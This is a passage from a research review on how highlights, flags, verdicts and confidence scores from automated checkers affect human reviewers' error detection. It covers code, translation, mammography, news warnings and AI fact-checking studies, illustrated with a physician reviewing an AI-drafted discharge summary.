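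| | No highlights | Probability-based | Edit-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Share of tests the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The speed advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was only borderline significant, although the ten-minute limit may have hidden part of it. The differences in tests passed look large but were not statistically significant. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore showed that well-placed highlights save time compared with badly placed ones, but not that highlights help programmers produce more correct code.

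The edit-based highlights were also close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A working product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps by learning from logs of programmers' past changes. Even the corrections behind these highlights were not fully reliable, because deleting the "0" passed every test but left the code wrong in one unusual case.

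Token probabilities helped the car shoppers and not the programmers, partly because the researchers arranged for them to work in the SUV task. Another difference is that the search tool applied them only to measurements, which usually have one right value, while the code software applied them to every token. A detector for discharge summaries that used token probabilities would probably do better if it scored only doses, dates and test results.

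Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, presents the code highlights as an example of how to set users' expectations. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

### Highlights for professional translators

Translation offers a test with experienced reviewers who can judge every marked word. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had professionals correct machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. Of the 42 translators who took part, 24 did the main editing. They worked with one of four displays, three translators per display in each language:

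- no highlights
- highlights from XCOMET, a detector trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its word probabilities varied when the software randomly switched off parts of the model
- highlights on text that at least two of three other professional translators had changed

The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations. In one, they removed the negation from "no significant differences were found". Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them. Translators with highlights corrected 60% when either of two automatic methods produced the highlights, and 63% when the highlights were based on human edits. The paper gives the gain as 16–20%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected roughly 40% more of the planted errors than those without.

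It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the highlights. The uncertainty-based method marked all 13 errors in both languages and XCOMET marked only 62%, yet translators corrected the same share with both. The display based on human edits left one planted error, a corrupted acronym, unmarked. The six translators using that display still corrected it more than half the time, while those without highlights never did. With so few translators per display, those six may just have been more careful people, or the highlights elsewhere may have made them more alert.

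The evidence on ordinary errors is even less consistent. Other translators marked the errors that remained in a sample of 148 short passages.

| Errors in the sample (average per translator) | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| After editing with no highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| After editing with XCOMET highlights | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
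| After editing with uncertainty-based highlights | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| After editing with highlights from human edits | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

In Italian, the highlights from human edits left by far the fewest errors, and both automatic methods left more major errors than no highlights at all. In Dutch, the uncertainty-based highlights did best, and those from human edits did worse than no highlights. Each figure after editing comes from only three translators, so differences between individuals probably explain much of this variation. But if highlights from human edits helped greatly and reliably, they should have reduced errors in both languages.

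The highlights also changed how much people edited. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without and 9–11% with them. To find out whether the highlights prompted unnecessary edits, Sarti and colleagues checked how often translators without highlights changed the same words. In Italian, translators who saw the XCOMET highlights changed 28% of the highlighted text, and those who did not see them changed 14% of it. So perhaps half of the edits to highlighted text happened because of the highlights. The highlights were still informative, because translators who did not see them would have changed only 6% of the text if it had been picked at random. The Dutch results show no such increase in editing, since translators changed 24% of the highlighted text when they saw the highlights and 28% when they did not.

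No display made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals affected speed more than the highlights did. The effect of highlights also depended on the subject. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of translators were slower with highlights than they were in a later round without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, some by a factor of three. The researchers suggest that a highlighted medical term may prompt translators to check terminology, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix.

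Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some found the highlights distracting because many marked words were correct. Others noticed that some errors were not highlighted, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. That is sensible for someone responsible for the whole text, and a physician who signs a discharge summary has much the same responsibility.

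### Reviewers who cannot judge the marked words

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people who could not check the marked words. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each person saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by someone who knew both languages. Bilingual annotators judged half of the translations safe. Participants decided first without help, then again with one of four aids.

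Suppose the English sentence is "Wash your hands for 20 seconds", but the Spanish translation gives the time as two seconds. The first aid, error highlights from XCOMET, would mark the Spanish words for "two seconds" in a colour showing how serious the error was. The second, an assessment written by a language model, might explain that the translation gives the wrong duration. The third, a back-translation into English by Google Translate, would let the participant read "Wash your hands for two seconds" next to the original. The fourth, a table of questions and answers, would list "20 seconds" from the original and "two seconds" from the back-translation as answers to "How long should you wash your hands?", with a colour showing that they differed.

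| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Wrong decisions that people corrected | Right decisions that people reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 |

The last two columns are out of 360 decisions for each aid. Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points with error highlights and 5.9 with the written assessment. Highlights were the only aid that did not improve accuracy significantly, but with gains this close and only 18 people in each group, that is weak evidence that they helped less than the assessment. There is stronger evidence that the question table was better than both, because people who used it ended up significantly more accurate than people with either highlights or the assessment.

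The written assessment led people to correct about as many wrong decisions as the back-translation and the question table did. It did worse overall because it also led them to abandon far more right ones. This was probably because participants couldn't tell a good assessment from a bad one. Someone who reads "20 seconds" next to "two seconds" can judge whether the difference matters, but someone who sees a mark on unfamiliar Spanish words can only trust it or ignore it. One participant complained that the highlights did not explain what the marked words meant.

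The comparison aids could also reveal problems, or their absence, in ways that highlights cannot. Five of the ten safe translations contained small faults, such as a different synonym or word order, and a reader can see from the back-translation that these are harmless. Two of the ten unsafe translations left out important information, and a question about the missing fact could get a different answer from the back-translation than from the original.

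Comparison has weaknesses too. Google Translate can make a mistake when translating back into English, and the reader will blame the original translation for it. The researchers also used errors that had been added to correct translations, many of which changed the meaning of the sentence. Such errors may be easier to spot in a back-translation than the awkward or ambiguous wording in real translations.

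A physician can at least read the flagged dose, but showing the chart entry next to it would help her in the same way as the question table.

### Code critics that find bugs and invent them

A flag can also come with an explanation of the problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that quoted parts of a piece of code and commented on what was wrong with each. For its training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the model learned to write critiques that would receive high ratings.

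CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by their limited knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

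The cost was that CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The more comments a critique contained, the likelier it was to include the real bug, but also the likelier it was to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

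quality score + b × number of highlighted passages,

where a second model predicted how highly people would rate the critique and b was a bonus for length. A larger b gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs and contained more false alarms. With their standard setting, a critique had four highlighted passages on average. They did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

The researchers also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor's review form started with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit or delete. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those contractors wrote alone.

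This does not show that the contractors became better at seeing bugs, because a contractor who accepted every comment without reading it would also have submitted a more thorough review. The contractors clearly rejected some false alarms, but they accepted others.

In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who worked without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. In about three-quarters of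 those answers, the second reviewer did not find a problem that serious.

Both code experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because Codex and the version of GPT-4 behind CriticGPT are long out of date. Today's critics may invent far fewer bugs. The tasks were also small. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code from single files, and noted that these did not represent the work they expected from future agents. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to mark with a highlight.

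### Liking highlights and finding errors

People's opinions of a display are weak evidence of whether it helps them find errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 IBM employees rated ways of showing which parts of an AI answer agreed with a source text. They preferred a design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. In both experiments, they also gave the answer higher trust ratings with this design than with no colours, even though the answer contained many errors. For a question about which films Beyoncé had appeared in, average trust rose from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7, although about half of the answer was wrong.

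The higher trust may have been reasonable. Most participants had already rated the plain answer as inaccurate, and the colours confirmed their view. The minority who had rated it accurate trusted it less once they saw the colours. Results for ease of checking were weaker. The favourite design significantly improved ratings of ease in the first experiment but not in the second, and some designs that scored individual words made checking seem harder.

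Do and colleagues did not count how many errors people found. The researchers set the scores behind the colours by hand or calculated them from errors they had inserted, so participants never had to deal with an unreliable detector.

In studies that measured both, reviewers' opinions of an aid often did not match how well they performed with it. The translators in *QE4PE* mostly thought the highlights had not helped them spot errors, but they corrected more of the planted errors than translators without highlights. Ki and colleagues found that people rated the written assessment and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although the written assessment led them to reverse many more correct decisions. A hospital that chose a display by physicians' preference could easily choose the one that helps them less.

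### When a flag is worth checking

The usefulness of flags seems to depend on how often they are right, whether the reviewer can judge the marked item, and how long a check takes. None of these experiments varied all of these separately, so this is an inference from studies with different people and tasks. A rough formula shows how they combine. If each check takes t minutes, the flags have precision p, and the reviewer recognises a share q of the real errors among them when she checks, then

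time per error found = t / (p × q).

In the earlier example, half of the detector's flags were correct (p = 0.5). If the physician can see the relevant chart entry next to the flag, a check might take 15 seconds, so she finds one error for every 30 seconds of checking, assuming she recognises every error. If she has to search the notes for three minutes each time, finding an error takes six minutes, or twelve if only a quarter of the flags are correct.

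The car shoppers had close to ideal conditions, because the red marks were reliable and a second query took little effort. The two kinds of code highlights differed mainly in p. For the people who could not read Spanish, the main obstacle was a low q, and a more accurate detector would have helped only if they trusted it. Even for professionals, q can be well below 1. When uncertainty-based highlights marked every planted error, translators corrected 60% of the errors and left the rest, either because they did not check them or because they checked and saw nothing wrong.

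Designers can therefore make flags more useful without improving the detector. Showing the chart's 2.5 mg next to the summary's 5 mg makes the check quicker and the error easier to recognise. This would be worth doing even for experts who read every line, since the translators who worked without highlights left more than half of the planted errors uncorrected.

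## What reviewers miss when a flag is absent or wrong

Putting the chart entry next to a flagged dose helps only if the detector flags the incorrect dose. If it flags a correct telephone number instead, or nothing at all, the physician has to find the error herself, and she may do worse than without a detector. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed dangerous drugs more often with faulty alerts than with no alerts. Much of the research on why this happens comes from mammography, where software has marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays for more than two decades. One group at the University of Warwick ran most of the laboratory experiments, on people without medical training.

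### How a flag affects the rest of the page

A flag draws a reviewer's attention to what it marks. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) explain that the visual system prioritizes bright, distinctive features, so someone reading a mammogram looks first inside a red box. If she finds nothing there, she moves to the next most promising area and continues until she finds something or gives up. Attending to the box can leave less attention for the rest of the image. Making the box faint wouldn't solve this, because the reader would then have to search for the box as well as the cancer.

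The absence of a flag also affects the reader, because it is evidence that a claim is right. If b is the base rate of wrong claims, r the share of wrong claims that the detector flags, and f the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake, then

chance that an unflagged claim is wrong = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

In the earlier example of a hundred claims, b was 5%, r was 80% and f was about 4%, so an unflagged claim has about a 1% chance of being wrong. The physician is therefore right to worry less about unflagged claims. But there are 92 of them, and if she skims them she will probably miss the one that is wrong.

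The 1% applies only to claims the detector checked. Claims in a sentence the software dropped still have a 5% chance of being wrong, although they look the same on the screen.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

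Two changes in behaviour seem to cause this. People stop searching sooner, and they require more evidence before saying a target is there (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory). Eye tracking supports the first explanation. When targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and were more likely to never look at the target.

Professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service. The service's readers missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The session may have differed from normal work in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole gap.

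In contrast to some other studies, Gur and colleagues found that changing how often abnormalities appeared had little effect on performance. But they measured performance by AUROC, which would change little if readers had only become more reluctant to call anything abnormal.

Flags can make the low-prevalence effect worse. In the example, errors make up 5% of all claims but only about 1% of the unflagged ones. A better detector would leave fewer errors in the unflagged text, and the physician might miss a larger share of those that remain.

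### Cancers with a mark, without one, and with a mark elsewhere

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) measured misses separately for absent flags and wrong flags. They pasted a cancer into some normal mammograms and trained 24 people to recognise it. Some images had a red box, the simulated output of computer-aided detection software. The researchers told participants that the box would most likely surround the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or missing. Of every 100 cancers, 60 had the box in the right place, 20 had it somewhere else and 20 had no box. A separate group of 24 searched without any boxes.

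| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Group that never saw boxes | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, people who were used to boxes missed a quarter of the cancers that had no box, significantly more than the 10.2% missed by people who never saw boxes. The boxes led people to miss some cancers but helped them find others, so the overall miss rate was about the same with the software as without it. With the software it was 11.5%, weighting the three kinds of cancer by how often they appeared.

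The 25.8% probably arose because people searched less when an image had no box. In this experiment, only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, about 0.5%, so a quick look was usually enough. Boredom may also have contributed, since people in the experiment with boxes searched 5,000 images in the low-prevalence condition, five times as many as the comparison group. Attention capture can't explain the 25.8%, because those images had no box to look at.

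The pattern was different in a harder version of the task, where participants had to look for any of four cancers and four harmless masses. When these were rare, people missed 3.0% of cancers with a box on them, 16.3% of those with no box and 24.4% of those with a box elsewhere. People who searched for the same masses without software missed 20.0%, so the absence of a box did no obvious harm here.

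However, people who saw boxes also reported masses much more readily. They reported one on 47% of the mass-free images with a box and 32% of those without one, compared with 13% in the group that never saw boxes. That readiness may be the main reason they missed fewer cancers.

A box in the wrong place also made people worse at judging the cancers they did find. They correctly called them cancers 60% of the time when the box was elsewhere and 74% of the time when there was no box. A physician reviewing text might similarly notice that a dose looks odd but decide it can't be serious because the software highlighted something else.

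### Marks on request or after a first reading

If marks cause these problems by appearing too early, it might help to hide them at first. Kunar tested two ways of delaying them. In each test, 20 people searched 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start and another 1,000 with the marks hidden at first. One image in ten contained a cancer.

In the first experiment, people could choose to see the marks after giving an answer. They did so on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer.

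| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: marks visible from the start | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: marks on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: marks visible from the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: marks always shown after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Optional marks reduced false alarms but increased misses, mostly because people didn't see marks that would have helped them. A physician who has to click a button to see the flags may often not click it, and Kunar's results give little reason to expect that she would do so for the drafts where she most needs the flags.

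In the second experiment, everyone answered once, saw the marks, and then answered again. Misses fell from 29% to 21% without a significant rise in false alarms. Kunar recommends this order as the default for clinics, and the US Food and Drug Administration already requires it for this kind of software.

The improvement came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. Showing marks later made no significant difference for cancers with no mark. For correctly marked cancers, it raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. The averages imply that people missed at least two in five of the cancers without a correct mark when marks were visible from the start, and at least a quarter when marks came later.

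This pattern makes sense if a delayed mark mainly prevents attention capture. The reader first looks at the image without a box drawing attention away from a cancer elsewhere. An image without a mark looks the same in both conditions, so delaying marks has less benefit there.

Kunar offers a less encouraging explanation. People may have taken a wrong mark as a sign that the software had found a cancer they had missed, and changed their answer to "cancer" without finding it. They spent about 1.25 seconds on the first answer and half a second on the second, so they probably did not search again carefully. They did not have to say where the cancer was, so an answer given for the wrong reason still counted as correct. But delayed marks did not increase false alarms on cancer-free images, and an increase would be expected if people were simply following the marks.

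For documents, it matters which explanation is right. A woman who returns for tests because of a wrong mark may still get the right diagnosis. But if a wrong flag leads a physician to change a correct telephone number, an incorrect dose elsewhere in the document remains uncorrected.

People could also be careless in an unaided first reading because they know that software will check the image afterwards. Kunar cites eye-tracking evidence that people who expected marks later looked at less of the image on their first search. In her experiment, any such carelessness did not outweigh the benefit of reading unaided first. But her participants were sometimes careless in both conditions, and in the first experiment she discarded 14.3% of the responses because they were too fast or too slow.

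### Messages about the whole image

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether location marks are the only cause of overreliance by replacing them with a message about the whole image. They ran four experiments with 152 people in total. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. Text beside the image gave the software's result without showing where the suspected cancer was, so this design is closer to an overall score than to a flag.

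The software warned of cancer on 20 of the 30 images that had one and on 90 of the 270 that did not. The experiments differed in wording:

- "Cancer Present" on suspect images, and no message on the rest
- "Cancer Likely" on suspect images, and no message on the rest
- "Cancer Present" on suspect images, and "Cancer Absent" on the rest
- "Cancer Likely" on suspect images, and "Cancer Not Likely" on the rest

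Across the four experiments, people still relied too much on the software. They missed more cancers when it gave no warning than when it gave one, and they raised more false alarms when it warned of cancer on a healthy image. The gap in misses was larger when the warning read "Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely", and when the other images had an explicit all-clear rather than no message.

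People also missed more cancers overall when the software explicitly marked images as clear. They missed the fewest when it showed "Cancer Present" on suspect images and nothing on the rest. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four wordings.

Unexpectedly, when some images carried the message "Cancer Likely" and the others carried no message, people missed more cancers on the images with the warning. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, since the images were the same in all four experiments. Each wording had a different group of participants, and no group worked without messages. The experiments are good evidence that overreliance can occur without location marks, but they are weak evidence about which wording is best and can't show whether any of the messages was better than no software.

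A low risk score on a discharge summary could have much the same effect as "Cancer Absent". A physician who sees "Risk of error: 2%" has a reason to read all ten claims less carefully, although the score does not draw her eye away from the dose in particular.

### Early computer-aided detection in real screening

Experienced readers should be better at ignoring incorrect marks. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight trained screening readers use computer-aided detection software on mammograms from 1996. The sample included 315 women who were diagnosed with cancer at that screening or later. The readers studied the films before looking at the software's marks.

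The readers recommended further tests for 82% of the women whose cancer the software had marked and 15% of the women whose cancer it had missed. Overreliance probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because the software and the readers both found obvious cancers more easily. The software had marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening but only 17% of those diagnosed later, many of which may have been barely visible in 1996.

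The readers also dismissed most of the false marks. They recommended further tests for 7% of the 555 healthy women with at least one mark, compared with 2% of the 306 without marks. The difference could arise partly because software and people both pick out unusual-looking tissue.

In one survey, about 92% of US mammography sites used computer-aided detection by 2016 (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretation time for screening mammography*). The evidence that it helped was mixed. Fenton and colleagues reported in 2011 that it led radiologists to raise more false alarms without significantly improving the cancer detection rate or the stage at which they found cancers. A later study by an overlapping team found that it helped radiologists detect more very early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and find invasive cancers at an earlier stage.

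Patterson and Kunar report that Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared screening with and without the software at many centres and found no improvement. The CADET II trial, however, found that one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it.

Radiologists probably looked at the marks, so ignoring them may not explain why they gained little. Schwartz and colleagues suspected from their own experience that radiologists ignored the marks, so they checked how long ten radiologists took to read 1,832 mammograms. Each extra mark increased reading time by about 4%, or roughly five seconds on a two-minute reading, although the study could not show what the radiologists were doing in the extra time.

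The laboratory results suggest another possibility, that radiologists found more of the marked cancers but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Ordinary screening data can't easily confirm this, because a clinic usually learns of a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. These results are now mainly historical, since today's AI-supported screening uses much better detectors and often a different workflow.

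### Headlines without a warning

Experiments with news headlines show that a missing flag can change what people believe about a statement. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and left the others plain. People rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a comparison group that saw no warnings. The study had 5,271 participants, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines, according to the Science News Explores article *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*.

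Attention capture is an unlikely cause, because participants had to rate every headline. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the headline had passed a check. That inference is usually a mistake on social media, where fact-checkers can look at only a small share of posts. It is more reasonable when software is meant to check every claim in a summary, but not for any claims the software skipped.

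Warnings work on the items that carry them. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), labels attributed to an AI system, fact-checkers, other users or the platform all reduced trust in false posts, and the AI labels had a slightly larger effect than the others. The effect of warnings on other content is less predictable. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites earlier research on measures that reduced belief in misinformation but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

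Warnings may raise or lower trust in unmarked items, depending on what people take them to mean. If people assume that somebody has checked everything, they will trust unmarked items more. If the warnings mostly remind them that false information is common, they may trust everything less. A physician reading a discharge summary with several highlights might assume that the unhighlighted text is safe, or decide that the whole draft is unreliable and read it all carefully.

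### Warning reviewers about the flags

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the flags can be wrong. Kunar and Watson tried this in three mammogram experiments with 40 people each. In each experiment, half the participants read about the benefits of the flags and half read about their drawbacks.

A mild warning that incorrect marks could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. A much stronger warning told people that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them. When half the images contained a cancer, people given this warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms, than people told to use the marks. When a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses.

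Even people told to ignore the marks still responded to them. The strong warning also did not significantly reduce misses on unmarked cancers in either experiment. Because nobody received neutral instructions, part of the difference between the groups could come from the encouragement the other group received. A line of small print saying "flags may be incorrect" is therefore unlikely to help a physician find an unflagged dose.

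### Marking the claims that passed

Software could also mark the claims it has checked and found correct, so that unmarked claims no longer seem to have been checked. Pennycook and colleagues found support for this in a second experiment, where people decided which headlines they would share. When some true headlines carried a "verified" tag, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. People could now see that an untagged headline had not been checked.

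Patterson and Kunar's experiments seem to conflict with the result for "verified" tags, since misses were more common with an explicit "Cancer Absent" message than with no message. But the "verified" tags were on true headlines, while "Cancer Absent" appeared on a third of the images that contained a cancer. It also appeared on every image without a warning, so no image looked unchecked.

This suggests marking each sentence of a discharge summary as suspect, matched to the chart, or not checked. The last label would cover any sentence the software dropped or could not compare with the chart. Unlike ordinary flags, this would show the physician which sentences only she is checking.

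The danger is a false approval. If the software approved the wrong dose because of an outdated chart entry, the physician would have more reason to skip checking that dose than if it were unmarked. If the software also showed the matching entry and its date, she could notice that the entry was out of date, but only if she looked.

### Prompts on every line

Another approach is to drop flags and ask the reviewer to check everything. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that does this for AI answers to search questions. It adds a prompt to each sentence, based on a list of common kinds of hallucination, to encourage the reader to check the answer line by line. It never gives a verdict. Because every sentence gets a prompt, the reader can't mistake a missing flag for a sign that a sentence is safe.

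In a study where 16 people tried the different designs in turn, the prompts significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, though the prompts took more time and mental effort than automated verdicts from a language model. The result is promising, but 16 people are too few to show how large the benefit is for reviewers in general, and the participants were searching for information, which is different from signing a medical document.

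At 15 seconds per claim, checking all hundred claims in the earlier example would take 25 minutes, while checking only the eight flagged claims would take two. Checking all of them would include the one wrong claim that the detector missed. But 95 of the hundred prompts would be for correct claims, and a physician who sees these prompts every morning may soon start clicking past them.

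## How verdicts and confidence figures change reviewers' judgments

A prompt or a plain flag leaves the conclusion to the reviewer, but checking software often adds a verdict and a confidence figure. It might print "not supported, 90% confident" next to the wrong apixaban dose, which would save the physician time. If it instead printed "supported, 90% confident", she would have to overrule it, and in experiments people often fail to do that.

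The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of the same AI fact-check of a sentence and measured how well they then judged that sentence.

### Nine ways to show the same fact-check

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini assistant gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

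The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotes, explained what the quotes implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on every claim and on the sentence. Its verdicts on sentences were right 87.7% of the time. Online workers with no special training in fact-checking, who did their own research, were right 75.1% of the time.

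People can add little to a checker that is usually better than they are. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 doubtful sentences mentioned earlier, where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower and its accuracy only 60.5%. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, judged these sentences along with some less doubtful ones. One group worked without help. Each of the other nine saw one form of assistance:

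- the search results alone (one group)
- the search results and the selected quotes (one group)
- some combination of the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence figure (six groups)
- two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts (one group)

Only the search results with quotes raised accuracy significantly, from 67.3% without help to 73.3%. (Jain and colleagues also give 69.3% for the unaided group in one place, but the lower figure fits their other results.) People who saw the search results alone scored 68.7%, and people who saw the opposing fact-checks scored 64.9%. Neither score differed significantly from the unaided group's. The opposing fact-checks contained twice as much text as any other display, so many people may have ignored them.

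The quotes were significantly better than the opposing fact-checks and than a verdict with a confidence figure, but not significantly better than the remaining displays. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that quotes help than that they are the best display.

### What people did when the checker was wrong

The averages conceal large differences between sentences the checker got right and sentences it got wrong.

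| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report that the fall from the unaided level was highly significant.)

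The quotes helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a checker can retrieve good evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose it retrieves the chart entry for 2.5 mg but labels the 5 mg in the discharge summary "supported". A physician who sees only the chart entry will probably notice the mismatch, but one who also sees the label and a fluent explanation may not.

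The people in the last row of the table saw a verdict and a reason for every claim, and they made far more mistakes than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Splitting a verdict into claims therefore doesn't protect reviewers from overreliance. But the display also included a verdict on the whole sentence, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the harm came from the claim verdicts.

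Showing a confidence figure didn't prevent overreliance either. The figure was never above 62% on these sentences, and the software labelled even 65% as "low". Yet people who saw the overall verdict with this figure did significantly worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Adding the figure to the full fact-check made little difference where the checker was right (84% with the figure, 86% without), and people still relied on the checker too much where it was wrong.

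It is less clear whether the confidence figure itself did harm. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a confidence figure did worse than unaided people, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042). People who saw the verdict alone also did worse than unaided people, though not significantly, so the effects of the two displays may not really differ.

Warnings and a bonus did not solve the problem. Participants had read several times that the fact-check could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double the pay of anyone who was at least 80% accurate, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong.

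Verdicts might be worth showing if the checker were right more often. Let a be the share of sentences on which it is right. If people kept behaving as they did in the table, their accuracy would be

with quotes: 79.3% × a + 64% × (1 − a)

with quotes, reasoning and verdicts: 86% × a + 45% × (1 − a)

On this rough calculation, reviewers are more accurate with the full display than with the quotes once the checker is right about 74% of the time. But accepting every verdict unread is as accurate as the checker itself, and this beats both displays once the checker is right about 76% of the time. Showing people the verdicts therefore gives the highest accuracy only between about 74% and 76%. Jain and colleagues found much the same for sentences with higher confidence, where some of the fuller displays did better than the quotes but the checker alone did better still.

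None of the displays saved time. People took longer per sentence with every form of help, and longest with the search results alone.

### Passages compared with explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) did find time savings, along with a similar problem. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked 162 people to check details, such as a study's location and main finding, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

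One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |
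| Right answers rejected (calculated) | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is misleading because they made different kinds of mistakes. As the last two rows show, people with explanations caught about half as many errors as people with passages, and made up for it by hardly ever rejecting a right answer. Those two rows are calculated from the rows above them, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers.

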